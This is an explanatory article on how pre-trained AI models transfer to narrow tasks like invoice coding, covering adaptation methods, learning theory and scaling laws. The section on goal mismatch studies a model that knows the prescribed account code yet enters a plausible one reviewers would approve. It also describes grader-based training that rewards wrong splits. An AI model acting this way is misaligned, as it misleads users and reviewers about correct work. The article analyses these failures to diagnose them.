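# How well general-purpose AI models transfer to narrow commercial tasks with little data, and where their training goals part from the user's

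## Pre-training, adaptation and the two kinds of failure

Transfer learning is the reuse, on one task, of what a model learned on another. In its most common commercial form, a developer trains a large language model at great expense on text from the web, books and software code. Another company then uses the model for a narrow task, such as assigning accounting codes to its invoices or checking its contracts, and may have only a few dozen worked examples. The company saves a great deal because it doesn't have to teach the model English, arithmetic or what an electricity bill is. How much more work the rest of the job takes depends on how much of what it requires the model has already learned, and on whether the habits the model acquired in training suit the user.

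### What pre-training leaves behind

Pre-training is the first, broad stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general data. For a language model the data are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the exercise is to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the average of

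−log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

over the whole body of text. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 1 would pay nothing at that position; one that gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 would pay about 6.9. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and so developers can train on trillions of tokens.

A model needs some grasp of what a text is about to predict its wording well. *Context Matters* (2026), a post on a Northeastern University blog about AI and accounting, gives the example of a passage that starts with a water bill and continues "This invoice is...". A model can only complete it well if it has learned what people tend to write about water bills. Learning to predict text also teaches the model that apples, pears and grapes are all fruit, which is commercially useful. Suppose a customer's past invoices charge apples and pears to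 a certain account. A classifier trained only on those invoices treats "grapes" as an unknown string. A pre-trained model already represents grapes as similar to apples, so it can make a good guess about where to charge them from the other two examples.

Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026), in *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, looked for this kind of ready-made grouping in 2,168 real invoices from seven clients of a UK accountancy firm. They used SBERT, a small model that turns a piece of text into a list of 384 numbers, without training it on any invoices. Utility bills, subscriptions and telephone bills received similar numbers, forming a group of "recurring bills". But the groupings followed the supplier more closely than the accounting category, and a simple classifier using those numbers did worse than a lookup table that gave each supplier its most frequent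 code. SBERT was also trained to give similar sentences similar numbers rather than to predict the next word. The result therefore supports the general idea that broad training leaves reusable structure, though that structure may not beat a list of suppliers on its own.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but is not yet much good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers before selling it as a general-purpose model. This second stage adds a training goal besides predicting likely text.

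### Ways to adapt a model, roughly in order of cost

Prompting with examples is the cheapest way to adapt a model. The user writes instructions and some solved cases into the model's input, and the model follows the pattern for that one request. A handful of examples is typical, and a few dozen often fit within the model's input limit. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing afterwards, and someone has to rewrite the prompt to improve the results.

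Retrieval automates the choice of what goes into the input. A program searches a store of documents, such as last year's invoices with their codes, and adds the few most similar ones to the prompt. The model's parameters again stay unchanged, and a new document can be used as soon as it enters the store. Retrieval needs no training set, but the store must contain useful documents. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an earlier post in the Northeastern series, points out that success depends heavily on the quality and relevance of the few examples in the prompt.

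Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the target task. In fine-tuning by imitation, each example pairs an input with the right output, and training raises the probability of that output using the same calculation as pre-training. The result is called an adapted model, and the original is its base model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts a model using less memory than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the base model multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA, with B tall and thin and A short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with an inner width of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. It can learn more from a large dataset, but it is more likely to cause what *Context Matters*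 describes as catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general abilities while it learns narrow ones.

Either form can start with few examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones. If those 50 change nothing, it recommends rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends including the best existing prompt in every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100, so fine-tuning at this scale builds on prompting. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, and the right number varies a lot between tasks. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning can shorten prompts, make use of private data without resending it in every request, and help a smaller, cheaper model do one job well.

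OpenAI is nevertheless closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing adapted models run until OpenAI retires their base models, which can happen quickly. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for adapted versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model dated April 2025. A company that wants an adapted model to last has good reason to prefer an open-weight base model, one whose parameters the developer has published.

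Reinforcement learning against a grader is a form of fine-tuning in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Training can change just the small LoRA matrices or the whole model. The company supplies the tasks, usually between dozens and a few thousand, and a way of scoring them, and pays for many attempts at each. The model learns to do what the grader rewards, which may not be what the company wants. For example, a grader that checks only whether the account charges add up to the invoice total will give full marks even if the charges are split across the wrong properties.

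Continued pre-training is usually one of the more expensive ways to adapt a model. Before any fine-tuning, the model is trained further on next-word prediction using domain text, which normally updates all its parameters. This requires no labelled examples, but it often takes billions of words of text, which few companies own. In 2024 OpenAI offered something similar, custom models that learn new domain knowledge through changes to the middle and late stages of training.

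The order is only rough, because model size can matter more than method. Ceccherini and colleagues took ten minutes to fine-tune the last layers of SBERT, a model with about 22 million parameters, on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. That may well cost less than sending a long prompt to a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) for every invoice in a year.

### An invoice, worked through

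Invoice coding means turning a supplier's bill into entries in a company's books. *More Than Meets the Eye* describes a property manager that handles 100,000 invoices a year from hundreds of vendors. For each invoice, a clerk must enter an internal vendor code, a property code, one or more ledger accounts, the dates and the tax.

Suppose a gardening firm bills this manager $900 for lawn mowing. A general model can extract the firm's name, the date, the total and the line item, and can classify mowing as maintenance, as businesses usually do. But it can't determine that the manager files the gardener under vendor code V-2207, or splits mowing across three properties by lawn area (50%, 30% and 20%), so that the right entries are $450, $270 and $180. Those facts are not on the invoice and were never in any public text.

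This failure is due to missing information. The model does not have the facts the task requires and was not given them. A larger model has the same problem. The remedy is to supply the facts by putting a code list in the prompt, retrieving past invoices, or fine-tuning on those invoices.

Past invoices do not always contain the rule, though. In an example from the same post, a bill lists tea, cookies and plates at $10 each, and the books show $20 in account A1 and $10 in account A2. If each item has a fixed account, three different rules fit. A second bill, for tea and plates only, with the full $20 in A1, would settle that the cookies belong in A2. A second bill identical to the first would settle nothing. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much a dataset can teach, and it gets worse when two clerks code the same bill differently. (The posts' author has an interest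 in invoice coding being hard: *Opinion Corner* (2026) describes a collaboration with industry since 2021, including a sabbatical year on an engineering team. The arithmetic holds regardless.)

One category in the UK invoices, the director's loan account, is a real case of missing information. It records money that passes between a company and its director. The same supermarket receipt can belong there or under ordinary purchases, depending on who paid and whether the purchase served the business. Ceccherini and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On this category, the best fine-tuned SBERT reached 0.53 from the invoice text. It reached 0.71 with a short description of the client's business added to the input and a slightly different training set-up, while every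 other category scored 0.86 or more. The description supplied some of the missing information, but not who paid.

### When the model has the answer and gives another

In a second version of the example, the model's input includes the customer's coding manual, which assigns mowing on unlet land to account 6480, "Holding costs". When asked which account the manual prescribes, the model answers 6480. But when it codes the gardener's invoice for an unlet plot, it enters 6150, "Grounds maintenance", which most companies would use and a hurried reviewer would approve.

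If the model does this because its training favoured the plausible-looking code, the failure is a goal mismatch, meaning that the model could do what the user wants but does what its training favoured instead. Both stages of training could cause this. Next-word prediction favours what similar documents usually contain, and most ledgers put mowing under maintenance. Training on ratings favours answers that raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of what looks normal. The customer wants the correct code, which is usually the common, normal-looking one but here is not. People raised this worry early on about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, arguing that it had knowledge it did not use for the user.

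The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Another thousand coded invoices may supply missing information, but they could leave a goal mismatch unchanged, or strengthen it if the clerks who coded them also chose the plausible account.

Telling the two kinds of failure apart takes an experiment, such as adding the missing fact to the input and checking whether the error goes away. If the error remains, and the model can produce the fact when prompted for it directly, missing information is a poor explanation. This still does not establish a goal mismatch, because models also make ordinary mistakes.

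Recent accounting tests show how common this third possibility is. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in ten invented companies, with every necessary file available. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Another AI model then sorted 74 low-scoring runs by the top three models into categories developed with accountants. Reasoning failures made up between 59% and 79% of each model's total. In seven of the 74 runs, the model derived a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it.

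In those seven runs, as in the mowing case, the right value was there and the answer contained a different one. But the study gives no reason to think that training favoured the wrong values, and a mistake in a long calculation explains them at least as well. Evidence for a goal mismatch would be errors that lean towards what training rewarded and become more or less frequent as the reward, or the model's cues about it, changes.

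Models that work as agents, opening files and running programs by themselves, also blur the other boundary. Benchek and colleagues describe one run in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 overlooked $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the company should have recorded as an asset. The model never opened the document containing the controlling rule, which was in the file system. It lacked that information when it answered only because its search was incomplete, so a bigger document store would not have helped.

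### How little is "little data"?

In-domain data are examples with the same kind of inputs and judgments as the target task. In practice, "little" data means anything from a handful of examples in a prompt to a few thousand. OpenAI reports gains from fine-tuning on 50 to 100.

A company can have plenty of data overall but very few examples of some categories. The UK firm's full dataset held 2,423 invoices in 42 categories, and only 14 categories had more than 20 examples. Ceccherini and colleagues kept the 12 categories with more than 40, so their headline accuracy of 96% leaves out the rare ones, where a shortage of examples is the biggest problem.

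They also simulated the arrival of a new client by training on six clients' invoices, adding a growing number from the seventh, and testing on the rest of that client's invoices. The supplier lookup table, which had done well before, did badly because the new client bought from different suppliers. SBERT needed about 100 of the new client's invoices on average to reach an F1 of 0.9, and DeBERTa, which is eight times larger, needed 174. SBERT had already trained on many hundreds of invoices from other clients under the same firm's category scheme, so a business with its own chart of accounts would probably need more than 100. The general model in the study, Qwen3-4B, did far worse when given no examples, but it has only 4 billion parameters and the researchers ran it with its reasoning mode off. They could not test a frontier model for confidentiality reasons.

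The shortage of in-domain data can also shrink as a system is used. When accountants approve each entry before it reaches the books, every correction is a new example. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes systems that learn from these decisions and gradually handle more cases alone.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well all this works:

- Theory gives the number of examples that suffices under stated assumptions, which real tasks may break.
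- Scaling experiments vary the amount of data and the size of the model, and so put a figure on how much in-domain data pre-training replaces.
- Controlled comparisons test an adapted model against its own base model, which isolates the effect of the adaptation.
- Company reports cover private data and expert judgments that outsiders can't reach, but the company picks which results to publish.
- Behavioural tests hold the information fixed and vary the incentive or the wording, and are the best means of detecting a goal mismatch.
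- Observations of deployed agents reveal which failures occur in long, paid work, though seldom what caused them.

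## What theory says about learning from few examples

It is impossible to prove that earlier training helps with an arbitrary new task. Theorists have to assume some link between the earlier training and the new task, such as similar inputs, agreement about the right answers or a common set of useful features. They then calculate how much data the link saves. Real tasks often lack the link, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the formulas.

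### When the user labels things differently

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no classification, where a learner has plenty of labelled examples from one setting (the source) and wants to do well in another (the target). Their example is a spam filter that has learned from existing users' email and now has to serve a new user. For any rule that the learner picks from a fixed class, with high probability and apart from an allowance for sampling error,

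target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Source error is the share of source cases that the rule gets wrong. Better training and more source data can bring it down.

The divergence measures how much the inputs differ between the source and target settings, regardless of their labels. Any two rules from the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair of rules, so it is large when the target contains many cases that are rare in the source. It can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the greater the divergence.

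λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the single rule that does best on both together. It is small if one rule can serve both settings, and large if the user labels the same inputs differently from the source.

Suppose two companies receive the same mix of invoices but, for 20% of them, disagree about whether the invoice counts as maintenance. The divergence is zero. Any single rule gets each disputed invoice wrong for one company or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.2, which means λ is at least 0.2. A rule that fits the first company's books perfectly has a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.2, and training on more of the first company's invoices would not reduce that target error. The same problem arises when two investors judge the same start-up by different standards.

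A company usually can't check λ in advance, because estimating it takes labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels wouldn't need the source. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they could treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for clothes.

Making the source and target inputs look more alike can do harm. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both settings, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so the divergence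 vanishes. But the "yes" cases are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Every rule's two errors therefore add up to 1, so a rule that is perfect on the source gets every target case wrong.

Deleting the customer's name from each invoice has a similar effect, since it makes two companies' inputs more alike and removes the only clue to whose chart of accounts applies. Putting the name back lets one rule serve both companies, so λ falls to 0. But the divergence rises because no source invoice carries the second company's name, so the bound is no better. The data still doesn't contain the second company's coding rules.

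Once the user has some target labels, the learner can train on a weighted mix of both datasets. Ben-David and colleagues found the weighting that minimises their bound. It ignores the source data once there are more than d/A² target examples, even if the source data are infinite. Here d is the complexity of the class of rules, and A is the sum of half the divergence, λ and a sampling term. With the values that match their review data, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. If disagreement over labels added 0.2 to A, the threshold would fall to about 1,900. A company with 50 examples is well below both. These figures describe the bound, which can be far from the true error, although the measured error curves had a similar shape.

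The bound's numbers mean little for a language model. The allowance for sampling error grows with the complexity of the class, and the review experiments had too little data for a meaningful figure even with only 1,600 word features. Next-word prediction is also a different task from invoice coding, so "source error" has no obvious counterpart. The argument about λ still applies, because it only requires that the right answer depend on something missing from the input. But with a language model, unlike a spam filter, the user can add the coding manual to the input by pasting it into the prompt.

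### When tasks share features but not answers

If the user can supply some labels, it is enough for the answers in the source and the target to depend on the same features; the answers themselves no longer have to agree. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) worked out how few labels are enough in this case in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*.

In their simplest case, each input is a list of d numbers. One matrix, common to all tasks, condenses the list into k features, and each task has its own k weights for turning the features into an answer. The learner first fits the matrix to T source tasks with n₁ examples each. It then freezes the matrix and uses the n target examples only to fit the k weights. Leaving out constants, a logarithm and the noise level, the expected squared error above the best possible is

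k·d/(n₁T) + k/n with the source tasks

d/n from scratch

With d = 10,000, k = 50 and n = 500, the target term k/n is 0.1. For a learner starting from scratch, d/n is 20, which guarantees nothing, because 500 examples can't determine 10,000 unknown weights. With 1,000 source tasks of 50,000 examples each, the source term adds 0.01, for a total of 0.11. A learner starting from scratch would need about 91,000 target examples to match that.

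The theorem requires a lot of source data for this gain, with at least 2k source tasks (100 here) and well over d examples in each. Every source example improves the bound, which is an advance on earlier bounds that treated tasks as random draws and improved only with the number of tasks. But no amount of source data reduces k/n, the error from learning the user's own weights.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the idea to features of almost any form and to other measures of error. The target term in their bound behaves like √(k/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The number of target examples the learner needs is still proportional to k, not d.

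Both results require diverse source tasks. In the linear case, the source tasks' weights must together cover all k directions about equally. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure this diversity with a number ν, which compares the average error a flaw in the learned features causes on the source tasks with the error it could cause on a new task. The source term is proportional to 1/ν, so it is ten times as large when ν is 0.1 as when ν is 1.

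The director's loan account depends on a direction missing from the source tasks. A simplified example has two features, what someone bought and who paid. If the correct answers to all the source tasks depend only on what was bought, every source task gives the payer a weight of zero. The learner could then replace the payer feature with anything and fit the source data equally well, so the source data can't teach it that feature. Because the loan account depends on the payer, ν is zero and transfer to this task is impossible. More source tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would more target examples while the features stay frozen. Fine-tuning could add the feature, but it would have to learn it from the target data alone, and Tripuraneni and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

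Real language models break several of these assumptions:

- The theorems assume that a shared set of features exists and that the learner's class of functions contains it. Nobody knows k for bookkeeping, or whether any small k would do.
- Pre-training has one objective, predicting the next token, where the theorems have T separate tasks with their own labels. Text on every subject plausibly supplies plenty of diversity, but no one can compute ν for it.
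- The general theorem needs the same distribution of inputs in every task. The linear one needs source inputs to vary in every direction in which target inputs do. Public text fails both conditions when the target is full of private codes such as V-2207.
- In both theorems, the last step fits the user's labels. A general model with three examples in its prompt takes no such step, and the last stage of its training rewarded answers that raters liked. The theorems can therefore say when a model lacks information, but they don't cover goal mismatch.

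### When earlier training does harm

Negative transfer occurs when earlier training makes a model worse at the target task than it would have been without that training. Whether it has occurred depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses a demanding baseline, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) tuned as well as possible on the target data alone. In the paper's linear setting, when the pre-trained models have more weights than they had source examples, transfer can beat this baseline only if the learner combines enough pre-trained models.

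Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, give a formula that can be applied to the earlier example. They consider linear tasks without noise and a learner that freezes the source features. Let α be the alignment between the weights that solve the source task and those that solve the target task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With unlimited source data and very strong feature learning, their formula for the target error approaches

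(1 − n/d)(1 − α²)

With n = 500 and d = 10,000, training from scratch gives an error of 0.95. Transfer gives an error of 0 if α is 1, about 0.71 if α is 0.5, and the same 0.95 if α is 0. Unlimited source data never hurts in this model, but it is useless for an unrelated task. Limited source data can hurt, because the features then also encode chance patterns in the source sample. Lauditi and colleagues saw the same pattern on real image datasets, where letting the features change during the second stage often worked better.

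*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows that abundant source data can do harm in a different setting. It studies two-layer image networks in which the target network inherits some of its weights from the source network and starts the rest at random. Each input contains a signal common to both tasks, a signal specific to its own task, and noise. When the common signal is very weak, thorough training on a large source dataset makes the inherited weights large but not useful, so they amplify the noise in the target data. This is consistent with the linear result, where there was no noise to amplify, but it means there is no general theorem that more pre-training can't hurt.

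The model that performs best on its source task is not always the best one to start from. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) shows that when tasks are only partly aligned, transfer benefits from stronger regularisation (a heavier restraint on the weights) than the source task calls for. In this setting, a developer who tunes a model purely for its own benchmark gives the customer a less than ideal starting point. Because all four analyses concern linear models or small, idealised networks, they show that negative transfer is possible and why, but not how often it happens to a language model with a broad training set.

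### Why larger pre-trained models might need fewer examples

In bounds like the one by Du and colleagues, more source data shrinks the source term but not the target term. Experiments suggest that each target example also reduces error more when the pre-trained model is larger. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, looked for a property of the pre-trained model that would explain this.

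They call the property caulkability, after the filling of gaps. Cut a pre-trained model in two, with a front part that extracts features and a back part that turns features into an answer. The target task is caulkable if some adapter, inserted between the two parts, brings the whole model close to the correct function. The learner then has to learn only the adapter. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected error falls with the number of target examples as

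n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1))

α (a different quantity from the alignment above) measures how smoothly the back part responds to changes in its input, and is at most 1. β measures how simple the adapter can be, with higher values for simpler ones. When α is 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2) if β is ½ and as n^(−4/5) if β is 2. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples in the first case and about 320 in the second.

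So if more pre-training makes a simpler adapter sufficient, it improves the exponent itself. The result depends on this condition, which Fukuchi and colleagues assume without giving a training method that guarantees it. Their experiments are consistent with the assumption. An image classifier with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar one with 26 million needed a deeper adapter. Results from two sizes of image encoder attached to a small language model also fit. But each experiment compared only two models and varied model size, whereas the theorem is about the amount of source data.

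The theorem's other assumptions, such as bounded answers and well-behaved noise, are mild for predicting a number or a yes-or-no label. The theorem does not cover text generation. Strictly, it does not cover LoRA either, because the proof is for one adapter in one place and LoRA changes many layers at once, though the paper sketches an extension.

Training an adapter on a few examples is more likely to work for some parts of a job than for others. A model that already distinguishes land that is rented out from land that isn't may need only a small adjustment to learn when to use account 6480. Vendor codes are arbitrary, so the adapter has to learn each one separately, however large the model is.

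### When transfer improves the rate of learning

Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, asked when pre-training followed by fine-tuning makes error fall at a faster rate than either dataset could achieve alone. Their learner runs ridge regression on the source and obtains weights w₀. On the target it then chooses the weights w that minimise

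(squared error on the target examples) + penalty × ‖w − w₀‖²

so that it moves away from the source solution only as far as the target data justify.

The analysis assumes that the same weights are correct for both tasks and that the inputs of both tasks vary along the same directions, with the variance in the j-th direction falling as j^(−a) for the source and j^(−b) for the target. Transfer then improves the exponent only under two conditions. First, b − a must exceed 1, so that the source covers the minor directions much more evenly than the target does. Second, the source dataset must grow more slowly than the target dataset, but not too slowly.

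In the paper's simulated setting, a is 2 and b is 6. If the target dataset grows 100-fold and the source dataset 32-fold, the error falls about 75-fold with transfer, 57-fold with the target data alone and 32-fold with the source data alone. The paper derives this rate for ridge regression from a close approximation to the error, and proves it directly for fine-tuning by a single pass of gradient descent.

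The second condition is the reverse of the usual commercial case, where the source dataset is enormous and the target dataset is tiny. Under the first condition, a source dataset at least as large as the target achieves the best possible exponent by itself, and target examples can improve only the constant. This result assumes that the same weights are correct for both tasks, which leaves nothing specific to the target to learn. The assumption fails for a company with its own coding rules, so the theorem doesn't justify skipping the collection of examples there.

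The same assumption affects whether one pre-trained model can suit every customer. Shabanzadeh and colleagues find that when transfer improves the exponent, a single source penalty is optimal for all targets. Hedges, who allows the tasks to differ, finds that the best penalty depends on how well the tasks align.

Language models are not linear, and Shabanzadeh and colleagues tested how far the pattern applies to them by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on educational web text and then fine-tuning it on Python code. With a fixed amount of web text, the fine-tuned model had a lower loss than a model trained only on Python when Python data were scarce, but the Python-only model gradually caught up as the Python data grew. When the web text grew along with the Python data, the fine-tuned model's loss could also fall faster at first, provided that training passed over the Python data only once.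 The difference in rate was smaller with repeated passes.

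## Measuring how much data pre-training replaces

Experimenters can measure how much data pre-training saves, without assuming a link between the tasks. They train one model on the target data alone and another on the target data after pre-training, then calculate how much more target data the first model needs to match the second. In the best-known measurement, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) studied models learning to predict Python code.

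### From English to Python

The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind almost all language models, in three ways. Some trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of ordinary text from the web, books and Wikipedia, and then on Python. The rest trained first on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, such as C and Java, and then on Python. Model size and the amount of Python each varied about 10,000-fold. The researchers measured each model's average loss (−log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next word) on Python files kept out of training.

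For each pre-trained model, the researchers looked up how much Python a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They then subtracted the Python that the pre-trained model had used. The difference is the effective data transferred, D_T. In one case, they trained a model with 40 million parameters on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. A model starting from scratch needed about 1,000 times as much Python to match it.

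Stray Python in the web text could have explained this. Without fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test this explanation, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If stray Python were the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself.

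### The transfer law and a worked example

One formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, in characters of Python.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the position of each token.
- k sets the overall scale, and is larger when the pre-training data help more from the start.
- α gives the rate at which D_T grows as the fine-tuning dataset grows. At 0 it would not grow at all, and at 1 it would grow in proportion.
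- β gives the rate at which D_T grows with the size of the model.

The formula holds only when data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as having at most a tenth of the Python data that a model of a given size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss.

Dividing the total effective data, D_F + D_T, by D_F gives a multiplier, which is close to D_T/D_F when D_T is much larger than D_F. The table gives the fitted coefficients and the resulting multipliers for a model with 100 million parameters.

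| Pre-training data | k | α | β | Multiplier with 10^6 characters of Python | Multiplier with 10^7 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | about 250 | about 38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | about 870 | about 110 |

For the text-trained model, N^β is about 1,100 and (10^6)^0.18 is about 12. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives a D_T of about 250 million characters, or 250 times the million characters of Python in the fine-tuning dataset. If the dataset grows to 10 million characters, D_T rises to about 380 million, which is only 38 times the dataset.

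Ten times as much Python thus raises D_T by a factor of 1.5, and the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6. A plausible reason is that pre-training on English text teaches things that a model trained from scratch has to learn from its first Python data. For example, Python files contain English comments and function names, and a name that has appeared once tends to appear again. Once a model has enough Python to learn this, most of what remains to be learned is specific to Python, and English helps little.

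Larger models benefit more from pre-training. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as fine-tuning on 100 times as much Python. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models continued to improve.

The formula is only approximate. For the 40-million-parameter model above, it gives a multiplier of about 470, but the measured figure was about 1,000. Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3, estimating that pre-training on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python and that 300 characters of examples in the prompt would multiply this by 2.8. They call this speculative because it goes 100 times beyond their largest models and treats the prompt examples as fine-tuning data.

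The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because general models train on enormous amounts of code. The study also tested only one target and used training settings chosen for learning text from scratch, so its results can't be used to estimate how many invoices a company needs to fine-tune a model. But its method is easy to copy. The researchers suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of an existing dataset before deciding whether to pay for more examples.

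### Ossification

With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did worse if they were pre-trained on text than if they were trained from scratch. The small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as models their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the parameters seem to harden during pre-training and then adapt poorly.

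This is negative transfer in a real language model, but few companies face these circumstances. It requires a very small model and ample data, whereas a company might have 50 examples and a model of several billion parameters. The researchers also acknowledged that better training settings might fix ossification, and that it might not occur in large models.

### The gap that more pre-training leaves

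The transfer law has no term for the amount of pre-training. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 snapshots of Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. He fine-tuned them on small samples from five datasets and fitted the resulting loss to

(A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Mikami and colleagues proposed this form for image models in 2021. p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the size of the fine-tuning dataset. A and α describe how pre-training lowers the loss, and β describes how fine-tuning data lowers it. α and β are not the exponents of the transfer law. E is the loss that remains even with unlimited fine-tuning data, because no text is fully predictable.

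G is the transfer gap. As pre-training continues, A·p^−α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches G·f^−β + E. More pre-training therefore never closes the remaining distance to the target, though more fine-tuning data can still reduce it. The target term in the bound by Du and colleagues behaves the same way.

One of the datasets was a fictional encyclopedia of biographies from an invented world. Its fitted values were A = 285, α = 0.73, G = 2.57 and β = 0.123. By the end of Pythia's pre-training, after 143,000 steps, A·p^−α has fallen to about 0.05. Even unlimited further pre-training would cut the reducible loss (the part above E) by only 2%, while ten times as much fine-tuning data would cut it by 25%. For a set of recent mathematics papers, where G is 0.17, unlimited further pre-training would cut it by 20%, and ten times as much fine-tuning data would cut it by 13%. A company's private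 vendor codes are more like the fictional encyclopedia, since no public text contains them.

However, G is a crude measure of distance. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, less than half that of a statistics textbook, although DNA looks nothing like English. Barnett explains that the genome has so little learnable structure that neither kind of training helps much. Emails from the energy company Enron had a larger gap (0.60) than the mathematics papers, even though only the emails were in Pythia's pre-training data. Each dataset also has its own β, so the gaps are not on a common scale. The study used one model size, and Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps.

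### Images, heartbeats, scans and particle jets

Researchers in other fields have since looked for similar laws. They generally find that pre-training saves data, but they disagree about the formula.

In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers with 2.5 million to 38 million parameters. They fitted a formula for the loss that adds separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Because the terms are added, extra pre-training images lower the loss by the same amount however many fine-tuning examples there are. In both language formulas, by contrast, pre-training helps more when there are few fine-tuning examples.

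The fit is unreliable in places. It used only four model sizes, and the exponent for model size was about 0.8 to 0.9 on three datasets but 25.4 on the fourth. An exponent of 25.4 would mean that doubling the model's size shrinks the model-size term by a factor of more than 40 million. Two of the four target datasets were also subsets of ImageNet, which supplied the pre-training images.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the transfer law to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They took transformers pre-trained to assign six diagnoses and fine-tuned them on six other tasks. Pre-training reduced the data needed for every task, especially those closest to the original diagnoses.

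The exponents differed greatly from those for Python, though. The exponent on fine-tuning data was 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, a distant task, and between 1.78 and 2.59 for three close ones. When it is above 1, the multiplier grows as data are added, so the benefit is not greatest when data are scarcest. The exponent on model size was negative on every task, so larger models saved less data. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since these transformers began to overfit beyond about 10 million parameters. The fit also relied on points picked at random from smoothed curves.

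In the same study, Li and colleagues found that the pre-training objective matters. They measured how far progress in pre-training carried over to 11 new datasets. Halving the excess loss in pre-training (the part above its floor) cut the excess loss on new data by about 9% on average for transformers trained to assign diagnoses, and by about 28% for those trained to fill in hidden heartbeats. Filling in heartbeats resembles next-word prediction because the model has to learn about the whole signal, not only the part that determines six diagnostic labels.

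*How close, and in which direction*

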